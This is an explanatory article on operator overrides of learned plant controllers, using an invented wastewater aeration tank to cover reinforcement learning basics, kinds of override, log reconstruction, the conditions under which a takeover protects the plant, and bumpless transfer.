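# Operator Overrides of Learned Plant Controllers: Safety Mechanism, Learning Signal and Measure of Trust

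## Control loops, operators and controllers that learn

Process plants, power utilities and water works leave most of their minute-to-minute adjustments to automatic controllers, and operators in the control room can overrule nearly all of them. An override is any action by an operator that replaces, restricts or redirects what the controller would have done. In a takeover, the simplest form, the operator switches the controller off and runs the equipment by hand. Other forms leave the controller on but change its target or narrow its limits. Operators did all this long before machine learning. Learned controllers are newer. Engineers fit their decision rules to data, and the controllers may keep changing while the plant runs. An operator's override can then become part of the data the controller learns from.

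### The loop and the layers above it

A wastewater plant can remove ammonia in a tank where bacteria use oxygen to turn it into nitrate. Blowers push air into the water, and a probe measures how much dissolved oxygen remains. In the control loop that regulates this oxygen, dissolved oxygen is the controlled variable, the quantity to keep in range, and airflow is the manipulated variable, the quantity the controller changes. The controller keeps comparing the probe's reading with a target called the setpoint, perhaps 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and adjusts an air valve to shrink the gap.

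In most plants a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller does this job. Budzynski (2024), in *Total ammonia aeration control (TAAC) theory*, writes it as

$$u(t)=K_P\,e(t)+K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau-K_D\frac{d}{dt}y(t)+\text{bias}$$

where $y$ is the measurement, $e$ is the gap between setpoint and measurement, and $u$ is the command to the valve. The first term reacts to the present gap, the second to a gap that has persisted, and the third acts as a brake when the measurement moves fast. Engineers tune the three gains $K$. Many loops do without the derivative term, and *From Step Tests to Soft Sensors* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis on full-scale treatment plants, describes the remaining two-term version as still the dominant structure there. In automatic mode the formula sets the valve. In manual mode the operator does.

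Control loops can be stacked so that each controller sets the target for the one below it, an arrangement called a cascade. *Taking Ammonia-Based Aeration Control to the Next Level* (Anderson, 2019) describes a cascade at the Denver treatment plant that Anderson helps to run. An operator enters a target for ammonia in the outflow. An ammonia controller turns that target into an oxygen setpoint, an oxygen controller turns the oxygen setpoint into an airflow setpoint, and an airflow controller moves the valve. The Denver staff also tried skipping the oxygen step and setting the airflow directly from the ammonia measurement. Over three months this used 10% less air on average than plain oxygen control, but the oxygen level swung too far, the valves kept moving, and the staff found it hard to arrange a safe fallback for a failed analyser. In the cascade, the oxygen controller is the fallback,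 so an operator who doubts the ammonia controller can switch it off and the bacteria will still get air.

The upper layer can use a more sophisticated method than a PID formula, such as model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model of the plant to predict some way ahead and finds the sequence of moves that best meets its objective within the limits. It makes only the first move, then solves the problem again at the next step. A learned controller can also fill this role. Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, call this arrangement supervisory control. The high-level controller sets targets, enforces constraints and picks operating modes, and PID or MPC controllers below it carry out its decisions.

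Engineers keep the safety shutdown system separate from the control loops so that one fault can't disable both control and protection. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers, and it trips equipment when a reading passes a fixed limit, whatever mode the loops are in. An aeration tank usually has few such trips. One might stop an overheating blower motor, which protects the blower but doesn't limit ammonia.

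### The operator and the historian

A control room operator looks after many loops at once. Operators watch trends and alarms, enter setpoints, switch modes, send someone out to look at a pump, and tell the next shift what happened. Much of this work depends on facts that no instrument measures. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, Ganesh Rao, whose start-up RLCore sells a learned controller to water utilities, gives the example of an American football game. The operator knows that the game is on and that the load will rise, but the software doesn't have that information.

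Weather is the more common case. Hernández-del-Olmo, Gaudioso and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Weather Soft-Sensor for Advanced Control of Wastewater Treatment Plants* that the usual oxygen controllers do not adapt to changes in flow and load, which come mainly from the weather, so operators change the settings by hand. They add that "storm" is partly a matter of opinion, since it means any change an operator considers large enough to move the setpoints. They trained classifiers to identify dry, rain and storm conditions from three inflow measurements and got about 85% right, although the labels came from a simulation benchmark's three weather files, not from operators at work.

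Operators tend to be cautious, too. Yunus and colleagues report that operators of digesters, the heated tanks in which microbes turn sludge into gas, often accept a lower gas yield to avoid upsetting the process.

Plants store measurements, controller modes and operator actions over time in a database called a historian. This data is easy to misread, and a controller that learns from it inherits all of its problems. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) lists them. A tag that looks like a raw measurement may be a filtered or clipped calculation. Compression may have removed detail from older records. An hourly query on a laboratory value that changes weekly returns numbers with no hourly information, and the setpoint of a loop that always runs in manual is a meaningless constant. Continuous plants also aim for steady operation, so years of records can cover a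 narrow range of conditions.

### Learning a control rule from data

Reinforcement learning extracts a control rule from records of what happened after past decisions. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set out the vocabulary for process engineers. The state $s_t$ is the condition of the plant at step $t$, as far as the controller can measure it. The action $a_t$ is what the controller chooses. The plant then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the step incurs a cost $c_t$ (many texts use a reward instead, which is a cost with its sign flipped). A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning is the search for the policy with the lowest expected total

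$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, set a little below 1, gives later costs less weight. With 15-minute steps and $\gamma=0.99$, a cost 17 hours away counts about half as much as the same cost now. An aeration controller needs to account for costs hours ahead because the process responds slowly. In one Denver trace, Anderson shows air still flowing at the higher rate in one zone 3.75 hours after the ammonia in the outflow had dropped below its target.

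The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the best policy,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and the best action in any state is the one with the lowest $Q^*$. Some invented numbers: just before the morning peak, an oxygen setpoint of 1.0 mg/L costs 4 units of electricity over the next quarter of an hour and leaves the tank in a state worth 30 units of future cost, while 2.0 mg/L costs 6 units and leaves a state worth 26. With $\gamma=0.99$ the totals are 33.7 and 31.7. The dearer setpoint wins, and a controller that looked only at the present step would have got it wrong.

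Nobody hands the controller $Q^*$. A basic algorithm, Q-learning, starts with a guess and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one observation can move the estimate. The update requires the cost and next state that followed $a$, the action the plant actually received.

Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, note that reinforcement learning does its heavy computing beforehand and almost none while running, whereas MPC solves an optimisation at every step. MPC handles limits on plant variables straightforwardly, but they rated reinforcement learning's methods for doing so as immature. They also found few trials of reinforcement learning on physical equipment, and most were small.

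A controller that learns only on the running plant has to try setpoints, including bad ones, to learn what they do. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as learning from historical data alone, without further interaction with the environment. In a process plant, according to *HOFLON* (2025), that data could come from any combination of manual operation and supervisory control, in unrecorded proportions. The operator's choices are therefore in the training set from the start.

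The method is weakest for actions that the data do not cover. The algorithm still estimates their cost, but there is nothing to check the estimates against, and the minimum in the formula above tends to select actions whose cost is underestimated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) lists the usual remedies: keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, biasing the estimates towards pessimism, or training several models together.

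Yunus and colleagues took the first route with their digester. The state had eight entries, including pH, temperature and the ratio of volatile acids to alkalinity, an early sign of trouble. The action was the daily feed of two kinds of waste. The basic reward was the day's gas production on a standardised scale, with 2 subtracted whenever the acid ratio rose above 0.3 or the pH left the range 6.8 to 8.0. They trained the policy on about 2.7 years of simulated operation and restricted it to actions near those in the data. They also treated each day as a separate episode, which removes the look-ahead from the formula, so the policy optimises only that day's reward. The policy has not run the digester, but in a simulated comparison with a year of real plant records, it produced 2.7% more gas. The probability that the gain was above zero was 0.524, close to even odds, as Yunus and colleagues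 acknowledge.

After offline training, engineers may let the controller keep learning on the live plant, in small steps, within tight limits and with someone watching. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning*, describe pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the target process as the most common way to transfer such a controller, and they call it unrealistic to assume that an offline dataset covers every situation. RLCore's product follows this pattern. According to the company's account in WaterWorld, the product starts from a year or two of plant history and then adapts continuously. An operator can take manual control at any time, and the software does not learn directly from the operator's actions during a takeover. These are all the vendor's claims, and results from the customer it had just signed were still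 about two months away.

### The aeration tank

From here on, the worked example is an invented plant with a single aeration tank and a learned controller at the top of a cascade like Denver's.

Aeration is worth optimising because it is expensive. Budzynski, who is arguing for a controller of his own design, says the usual figure is about half of a treatment plant's energy, with reports of up to 75%. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2023), too much air also causes poor sludge settling, more foam, and damage to the low-oxygen zones where plants remove nitrogen. Anderson estimates that controlling aeration by ammonia level in Denver saves 10% to 20% over oxygen control alone. Zhan and Ikehata, in *Energy-Saving by an FF-FB Control Strategy Using Ammonia as an Indicator*, report that a large plant used 19.4% less air with ammonia-based control than with a fixed oxygen setpoint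 of 2.0 mg/L.

The savings exist because extra oxygen buys less and less. A standard curve, which Budzynski reproduces, makes the rate of ammonia removal proportional to

$$\frac{DO}{0.5+DO}$$

with dissolved oxygen $DO$ in mg/L. At 0.8 mg/L the bacteria work at 62% of their maximum rate, at 2.0 at 80%, and at 3.0 at 86%. The last milligram adds six points and the blowers still have to supply it. When a heavy load arrives, those six points may be what keeps the plant inside its permit.

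In the example, the learned controller chooses the dissolved-oxygen setpoint every 15 minutes, anywhere from 0.8 to 3.0 mg/L. Its state includes the inflow, the ammonia at both ends of the tank, the oxygen level, the water temperature and the time of day. Its cost for each step is

$$c_t=E_t+w\,A_t$$

where $E_t$ is the cost of the electricity, $A_t$ is the ammonia that leaves in the outflow, and $w$ is the price that the engineers have put on a unit of ammonia. Ordinary loops underneath hold whatever setpoint arrives. In a takeover the operator switches the learned controller off and types in the oxygen setpoint; the lower loops stay on.

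The record covers 1,000 hours, 900 of them dry and 100 stormy. Operators run the tank by hand in 5% of the dry hours and 80% of the storm hours.

| | Dry | Storm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the record | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Operator in control | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Learned controller in control | 855 | 20 | 875 |

Time in automatic, the share of hours with the controller switched on, is therefore 87.5%. All of these numbers are invented. The literature supports the pattern that operators step in when the weather changes, but it contains no evidence on whether 80% is typical.

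Each of those takeovers plays three roles. It is a safety measure, because an operator who may know something the sensors don't measure replaces the controller's decision with their own. It also adds to the data for the next round of training, which will draw on the 80 storm hours of operators' setpoints and 20 of the controller's now in the historian. Finally, it is evidence of how much operators trust the controller, which they left on through nearly all the dry weather and switched off for most of the storms.

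## What counts as an override

An operator who switches the controller off during a storm has clearly overridden it. It is less clear whether narrowing a limit and then forgetting about it counts as an override, or holding back some of the inflow so that the controller settles by itself. Anyone who wants to count overrides, or train on them, needs a rule that covers these cases too.

### Definition and notation

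At each step $t$, the learned controller reads the state $s_t$ and computes a proposed action $a_t^C=\pi(s_t;g,\ell)$, where $g$ is its target, if it has one, and $\ell$ is its set of limits. The plant receives the executed action $a_t$, which equals $a_t^C$ if nobody interferes.

An override is a change an operator makes, while a controller is in service, to the rule that maps the plant's state to the executed action. The operator can replace the rule's output or change the target or limits inside it. An act that changes only the state is not an override. Otherwise almost anything an operator does to the plant would count, because it eventually affects the controller's measurements.

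A switch $m_t$ says who acted: 1 for the operator, 0 for the controller. With $a_t^H$ for the operator's choice, a takeover is

$$a_t=(1-m_t)\,a_t^C+m_t\,a_t^H$$

A clamp or a new target leaves $m_t$ at 0, and $a_t^C$ is then what the controller would have proposed under the old settings. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator sets a minimum oxygen setpoint of 1.5 mg/L. This clamp is in force but changes nothing when the controller proposes 1.9 mg/L, whereas it binds when the controller proposes 1.1 mg/L, and the plant gets 1.5 mg/L. In a takeover, the operator may happen to enter exactly what the controller would have chosen. So neither the switch $m_t$ nor the gap between $a_t$ and $a_t^C$ is enough on its own to identify an override.

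The operator decides using $o_t=(s_t,x_t,z_t)$. Here $x_t$ is information, such as a maintenance log, that is in the plant's records but not in the controller's state $s_t$. The last part, $z_t$, is information that nobody records, such as a phone call, a smell or a memory of last winter.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also recommends that logs record proposed and executed actions separately, along with what triggered each takeover and how it ended. Building automation already has a data structure that can keep the two actions apart. In BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, several parties can command the same object at 16 priority levels, and the command with the highest priority takes effect (OPC Foundation, *Terms used from BACnet standard*). In Beckhoff's *Priority controller*, the control program writes at level 15 and the operator at level 8, so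 the program's value can stay stored while the operator's higher-priority value controls the equipment. Without such an array, a new command overwrites the old value, according to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*.

Process plants often lack even the controller's proposed action, $a_t^C$. According to a device manual from the instrument maker Yokogawa, a control block in manual mode does not calculate its output. Engineers can recompute $a_t^C$ for a learned controller afterwards if they saved the state and the policy version. This tells them what the controller would have proposed in a state the operator had already helped create, but not how the plant would have run with the controller on.

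### The kinds of override

| Kind | What the operator replaces | How long it lasts | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The controller's whole decision | Often minutes or hours, until someone switches back | A mode change, then the operator's entries |
| Setpoint change | The target | Until the next change | New target, often the old one; controller still on |
| Limit clamp | Part of the allowed range | Open-ended | One changed limit; controller still on |
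| Removal of one variable | Decisions about that variable | Until someone restores it | The variable's service status; controller still on |
| Rejection of a recommended move | One move | One decision | A refusal, or only a missing acceptance |
| Emergency stop | All normal control of the equipment | Until restart | The stop command and the shutdown |

An operator can take over a loop without the record showing "Manual". Yokogawa's documentation describes the modes of Foundation fieldbus, a standard for networked instruments. In Remote-Cascade mode, a loop gets its setpoint from a supervisory program. In Automatic, it uses a local setpoint, which an operator can type in. If the aeration tank followed these conventions, each storm takeover would switch the oxygen loop from Remote-Cascade to Automatic, and a search for "Manual" would find none of the takeovers.

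Setpoint changes are easy to overcount as overrides because entering targets is a normal part of an operator's job. For example, an operator who lowers an ammonia target because a stricter summer permit has started is redirecting the controller, which fits the definition of an override. A count of overrides should list setpoint changes separately.

Clamps are easy to undercount. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant on advanced process control, describes a refinery where operators had gradually tightened most of the limits until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. He calls this the most common issue he has seen with multivariable controllers, though he gives no counts. He writes that most plants let operators change limits and drop single variables, but a few lock the limits, which leaves an operator who disagrees little choice but to switch the controller off. The mix of overrides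 at a site therefore depends partly on what the software allows.

When one analyser fails, the neat solution is to drop the affected variable and let the controller run the rest. Siang and colleagues warn that the controller's overall status may still be ON when this happens, so an analyst has to query each variable. But Boder reports that operators tend to switch off the entire controller rather than isolate the problem, which makes trouble with one variable look in the record like a rejection of everything.

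Rejections occur only where a controller recommends moves and a person decides whether to make them. Siang and colleagues describe a comparable switch for laboratory results. The system generates a pulse if the operator accepts a result and no pulse if the operator rejects it. If a plant recorded responses to recommended moves this way, a rejection would look the same as no response from an operator who was away from the desk.

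An emergency stop overrules the learned controller along with everything else. It counts as an override when an operator triggers it, even if the operator isn't thinking about the controller, but not when a sensor does. BACnet has separate priority levels for the two, "Manual Life Safety" and "Automatic Life Safety".

### Look-alikes

In control engineering, an "override" doesn't require an operator. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, in *Systematic Design of Active Constraint Switching Using Selectors*, give the term as the common name for logic blocks that switch between controllers. In an example from Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, an operator sets the opening of the feed valve from a gas well. A pressure controller computes its own opening to keep the well's pressure from falling below 170 bar and damaging the reservoir, and a selector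 passes on the smaller value. When the pressure controller's value is smaller, the automation overrides the operator. Skogestad finds the term a bit misleading for another controller in the scheme, because cutting the feed there is optimal.

Current work uses both meanings. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) compares an AI system with a controller whose "override loops" cut production near a constraint. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) labels level 8 "Operator override". A keyword search for "override" will return both.

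An interlock is a fixed condition that stops equipment or prevents it from starting. Instrumentation Tools' *Override Control Functions* shows a water pump with two layers of protection: a selector that moderates the pump's action when the water level gets low, and a trip, set at a lower level, that keeps it from running dry. Neither is an operator override, because both act automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Process Valve (PVLV)* has a function that lets maintenance staff bypass some interlocks but not others. Although a person performs the bypass, it disables a protection and leaves the learned controller's rule unchanged, so it should be counted separately from overrides.

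Automatic safety filters are the closest in form to operator overrides. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three types, which replace an unsafe action, project it onto a nearby safe one, or mask unsafe options before the controller chooses. The first two produce a proposed and an executed action, as a takeover does, but the filter applies an explicit rule and has no $z_t$. In the paper's tests, adding the safe action to the training record helped the projection method and harmed replacement, so a log should hold both actions. The filter can be simpler when a language model is in charge. In *OperAItor* (2026), software sends an agent's out-of-range setpoints back for correction before they reach a simulated plant.

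A controller can also drop to a fallback by itself. According to Yokogawa, modes change when an operator commands it, when a linked block changes mode or when the quality of a signal changes. NI's *foundation fieldbus operational modes* explains that fieldbus devices store both a target mode and an actual mode. Comparing the two helps distinguish an operator's override from an automatic fallback. If the oxygen loop dropped its supervisory controller because a probe failed, the target will often still be Remote-Cascade while the actual mode is Automatic. If an operator asked for the change, the target will have changed too.

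*AutoIntervene* (2026) describes robot arms whose software passes control to a human operator when the policy's proposed actions look insufficiently supported by its data. The operator then acts, so $m_t$ is 1, but the operator didn't choose when to take over. Counting such handovers as overrides would mistake an automatic trigger for the operator's own doubt about the policy.

### Hard cases

Suppose an operator switches the learned controller off for 40 minutes so that a technician can clean the tank's ammonia probe. This is an override, because the controller was in service and the operator replaced its decisions. It reduces time in automatic just as taking over during a storm would, but it doesn't reflect the operator's opinion of the controller's choices. The mode record is the same in both cases, and only the maintenance log, which is part of $x_t$, can distinguish them.

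A clamp that stays in place for months is a single override event. Over 90 days, a floor of 1.5 mg/L applies to 8,640 quarter-hour decisions. If the controller would have gone lower in 2,592 of them, the clamp constrained 30% of the decisions, but an override rate based on events would still count it once. At the end of the 90 days, a query of the past month's events would miss the clamp altogether. By then the operator who set it may have forgotten why or moved to another plant, so it is weak evidence of what anyone wants today.

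An operator who holds stormwater in an upstream basin, knowing that the controller will respond to the lower flow by reducing aeration, has not overridden it. The operator changed the state $s_t$, and the controller applied its usual rule to the new state. Rejecting a bad laboratory result is not an override either. The drawback of this definition is that an operator who distrusts the controller can steer it all day without adding to the override count. Counting any influence on the controller as an override would be worse, because every pump start would then count.

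An operator who looks at the trends and considers a takeover but leaves the controller on has not overridden it, because nothing changes in the rule. The record would be identical if the operator had been busy with another unit. In an advisory system, inaction blocks the controller's move instead of letting it go ahead, so an analyst has to know which kind of system was running.

### Reconstructing overrides from logs

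Control systems already record much of the data needed to identify an override. ABB's *800xA Audit Trail* lists what one large vendor's system stores about an operation: the date and time, the workstation, the user's name, the type of operation, and the object it affected. The OPC Foundation's *AuditWriteUpdateEventType*, part of its industrial communication standard, adds the new and old values, although a server that doesn't have the old value may leave it empty. The standard also distinguishes when the user acted from when the server recorded the action, and includes whether the system could carry out the request.

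Not every plant has such a log. A contributor to the forum thread *About operator action log in ABB 800Xa* points out that the audit trail is a licensed option that someone must also configure. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that even where such logs exist, they rarely get much use.

Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues at ABB tried to change that in *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*. They used six months of data from a medium-sized power plant that stores 8,000 signals and about 80 million events a year, or roughly 150 a minute. Their method has four steps.

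1. Pick an operator action and gather the events around it. A long enough quiet gap on either side marks the end of the case.
2. Look for a cause by comparing moving averages of the signals just before the case with their normal values. A signal that differs by more than a threshold is a candidate.
3. Group cases in which operators followed similar strategies.
4. Extract the usual sequence of actions from each group, filter out rare steps, and have an expert check the result before operators see it.

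Schmidt and colleagues aimed to turn past interventions into instructions, for example for the burner of a waste incinerator. Finding overrides is a slightly different task, and the time limit used to group actions into cases can cause errors. Suppose the tank's operator switches the controller off at 02:10, enters setpoints at 02:11 and 02:55, and switches it back on at 06:20. If the limit between actions is one hour, the return to automatic becomes a separate case, while a four-hour limit keeps the takeover whole but may include unrelated work. Schmidt and colleagues describe the choice of time limit as unfinished.

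For takeovers, the analyst can avoid the problem by pairing each switch-off with the next switch-on. For clamps and dropped variables, they need to use the individual changes to build a table of the limits and service status at every step. The analyst can then remove trips and automatic fallbacks, recompute $a_t^C$ where the stored state allows it, and mark the steps where the override was binding.

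The search for causes can also miss the real one. For this plant, Schmidt and colleagues compared only signals that were part of the case. In a storm takeover, those would include the controller's status and the oxygen setpoint but not the inflow, which explains the takeover. Adding more signals would fix that example but produce more coincidental matches. The article does not report how often the inferred causes were right.

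Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues, in *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, looked for links between alarms and actions in a log of 13,917 events. If $|A>B|$ is the number of times event $B$ directly follows event $A$, their basic measure is

$$A\to B=\frac{|A>B|-|B>A|}{|A>B|+|B>A|+1}$$

They kept links that scored at least 0.9. An action that followed an alarm eight times and never preceded it scores 8/9 and is dropped, while one that did so nine times scores 9/10 and is kept. This threshold is sensible for finding routines, but it excludes a rare override in an unusual storm. The remaining patterns also need interpretation. In one, some alarms cleared because an operator had opened a valve, and others because an operator had changed the alarm limits.

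Hu and colleagues separate actions that control systems can easily log, such as adjusting a setpoint, from those they usually can't, such as talking to colleagues, checking notes and thinking about causes. The patent *Method for identifying a sequence of events associated with a condition* describes control-room operators who learn the state of equipment by talking to field staff, who also take some actions locally. Much of $z_t$ consists of such conversations.

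The most damaging gap is the reason for the override. Neither ABB's list nor the fields that the OPC standard adds for a changed value include it. Amazu and colleagues gave 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, a simulated formaldehyde plant and timed how long they took to switch a valve from automatic to manual after a fault. They knew why the participants switched because they had introduced the fault themselves. In real plants, the reasons Boder lists can all produce the same log entry. They include a missing constraint, a model that has drifted, poor tuning, an operator who missed the training, and an operator who just likes to run the plant manually.

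## The override as a safety mechanism, and the conditions it depends on

The usual argument for letting a learned controller run live equipment is that an operator can take over if it goes wrong. That argument depends on five conditions. The operator has to notice the problem in time and judge it correctly. They need the authority to act and a switch that works. The handover must not upset the plant, and running by hand must be safer than leaving the controller on. A takeover protects the plant only if all of these hold on the same occasion, so its chance of success is a product:

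$$P=p_{\text{notice}}\;p_{\text{judge}}\;p_{\text{switch}}\;p_{\text{handover}}\;p_{\text{manual}}$$

Each factor is the probability that one condition holds, given that all the earlier ones hold. If every factor were 0.9, a value chosen for illustration, $P$ would be only 0.59.

Process engineers already discount human responses in a similar way. In *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), which sets out a method for checking whether a plant has enough safeguards, the Center for Chemical Process Safety typically assumes that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. That figure applies only if the operator has enough time to respond and the alarm doesn't rely on the equipment that failed.

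### Time to notice and act

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives two reasons why operators may notice late. People can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A good controller also hides a developing fault by compensating for it. If the air diffusers in an aeration tank slowly clog, the controller raises the airflow to keep the oxygen reading on target, so the oxygen trend shows the problem only once the blowers reach maximum output.

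The time available can be calculated for the invented tank. Suppose that a storm adds ammonia at 8.2 mg/L per hour, and that the bacteria could remove 10 mg/L per hour at full speed. The outflow probe has fouled and reads low, so the learned controller keeps the oxygen setpoint at its minimum of 0.8 mg/L. There the bacteria work at 62% of their maximum and remove 6.2. If the true ammonia level starts at 1.0 mg/L and the permit allows 4.0, then

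$$T_{\text{available}}=\frac{4.0-1.0}{8.2-6.2}=1.5\text{ hours}=90\text{ minutes}$$

The time needed has four parts:

$$T_{\text{needed}}=T_{\text{notice}}+T_{\text{diagnose}}+T_{\text{act}}+T_{\text{respond}}$$

Suppose the operator notices after 40 minutes, takes 20 to work out that the probe is wrong and 5 to switch over and enter a setpoint, and the oxygen then takes 15 minutes to rise. The total is 80 minutes, and ammonia peaks near 3.7 mg/L. Twenty minutes is not a long time for diagnosis. Bainbridge mentions process operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift just to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

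Noticing is the weakest part, because the alarm and the controller use the same fouled probe. An operator who relies on hand-held tests has to take one within the first 50 minutes of the storm. If the storm begins at a random moment between tests, testing every two hours achieves this 42% of the time, and testing hourly 83%. Both figures are optimistic, since a test in the first few minutes would look normal. A second probe with its own alarm would improve safety here more than a better takeover switch.

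Whether the override works also depends on the setpoint. At 3.0 mg/L, the bacteria remove 8.6 mg/L of ammonia per hour, and the ammonia level slowly falls. If the operator enters a customary 2.0 mg/L, they remove 8.0 mg/L per hour, which isn't quite enough, and the tank would still exceed its permit about 100 minutes later if the storm lasted that long.

Optimisation reduces the time an operator has to intervene. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), Richard McCormick, an engineer whose firm installs advanced controllers, says that MPC removes the safety cushion operators keep between the process and its limits. He counts this as a benefit, and economically it is one. But if the tank had been running at 2.0 mg/L when the storm arrived, ammonia would have risen by 0.2 mg/L per hour instead of 2.0, and the operator would have had 15 hours instead of 90 minutes.

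A plant could instead require the operator to approve every move, and CISA does advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. But the tank's controller makes 96 decisions a day. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research, says AI companies have found that users of software agents get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny. It also cites measurements in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. Those users weren't operating plant equipment, but the pattern suggests that approving every step is a poor substitute for knowing when to intervene.

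### Judging the situation correctly

Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, noticed a problem almost at once and had full authority and working switches, but their actions made the accident far worse. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, gives the sequence. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let coolant escape. About two minutes later, the falling pressure automatically started pumps that inject emergency cooling water. Within a few more minutes, the operators had shut down one of these pumps and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

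The operators did this because the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the coolant, seemed to be filling up, and their training had taught them never to let it fill completely. Its level was normally a good guide to how much water the whole system held, but with the valve at the top stuck open, the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the valve had closed because a panel light had gone out, but the light going out showed only that the signal holding the valve open had stopped. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Nobody closed the backup valve for over two hours, and by then the core was badly damaged.

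The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been relatively insignificant. It put much of the blame on training, procedures and control room design. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back emergency cooling in similar circumstances 18 months earlier. An engineer had urged the reactor's manufacturer to send out clear instructions, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island. The operators there overrode a fixed safety function with a simple purpose, whereas a learned controller's actions are usually harder to interpret.

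Operators already can't tell from surprise alone whether a model predictive controller (MPC) is making a good move or a bad one. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*, point out that an MPC's moves can be non-intuitive even when they are correct, and completely inappropriate after a failure or in an operating regime its designers didn't consider. They cite earlier work by Forbes and colleagues, who found that operators commonly switched MPC off because its move differed from the one they would have made, or because they didn't understand it. An operator who takes over for either reason will sometimes stop a good move.

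Ranjan and Kaisare built their testbed at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to study this experimentally. It simulates two cooled reactors and a heated separator, with some material recycled, and has nine measurements and nine valves. The reactors turn a feed A into a product B, but if they run too hot, B turns into an unwanted by-product C. An MPC controls the product's composition by choosing temperature setpoints, and ordinary loops hold those temperatures, an arrangement much like the aeration tank's cascade. Participants work at screens that resemble a real control room's, including one that tabulates what the MPC is doing, while the researchers introduce disturbances and failures. The system logs every keystroke and mouse movement and can run with eye trackers and electroencephalography, which records brain activity.

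A researcher can therefore know whether the MPC was right when a participant switched it off, which is rarely possible from plant records. The 2020 conference abstract describes the apparatus but gives no results. An experiment could show some participants the MPC's planned moves and others only the current one, then compare how many correct moves each group interrupts. Explanations from the controller might also reduce these interruptions, although CISA calls it an open question whether present techniques for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial equipment.

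### Authority and a working switch

Software can take away milder forms of override and leave only the off switch, as Boder's plants with locked limits show. CISA advises owners to settle such matters in the vendor contract, including the conditions for disabling AI features, and to give the operator that control.

The switch must be independent of the software it is meant to stop. If the learned controller runs on its own server, a "stop" button on that server's screen may freeze along with the program. It is safer to put the switch in the basic control system. When the operator selects local mode there, the oxygen loop ignores any setpoint the learned controller sends, whether or not the server is responding.

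Giving operators the authority to take over can be harder than giving them a button. A takeover can lose electricity or production, which everyone sees the next morning, but nobody sees the accident it prevented. If managers ask operators to explain each takeover but not each hour in automatic, operators will tend to wait until they are sure. In the storm example, waiting ten more minutes uses up the whole margin.

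### The mechanics of the handover

Switching between manual and automatic can itself jolt the plant. Suppose an operator has been moving the tank's air valve by hand and has it 60% open. The oxygen reading is 1.5 mg/L and the setpoint is 2.0, so the error $e$ is 0.5. A two-term controller computes

$$u=K_P\,e+I$$

where $I$ is the accumulated integral term. With an illustrative gain $K_P$ of 10% per mg/L and an $I$ of 30% left over from before the takeover, its first command in automatic is 35%, and the valve lurches from 60% to 35%.

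Bumpless transfer prevents this by choosing the integral term so that the first automatic command equals the present valve position:

$$I_0=u_{\text{manual}}-K_P\,e=60\%-5\%=55\%$$

The integral then corrects the remaining error gradually. Many controllers keep the term ready all the time by tracking the actuator, a method Åström and Hägglund describe in *Advanced PID Control* (2006):

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=K_I\,e+\frac{1}{T_t}\left(u_{\text{actual}}-u\right)$$

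Here $u_{\text{actual}}$ is the real valve position and $T_t$ sets how quickly the controller follows it. If the operator or a physical limit holds the valve somewhere else, the second term pulls the controller's command towards the real position. Without tracking, the integral would keep growing while the valve was fully open, and the controller would keep commanding airflow long after the oxygen had recovered.

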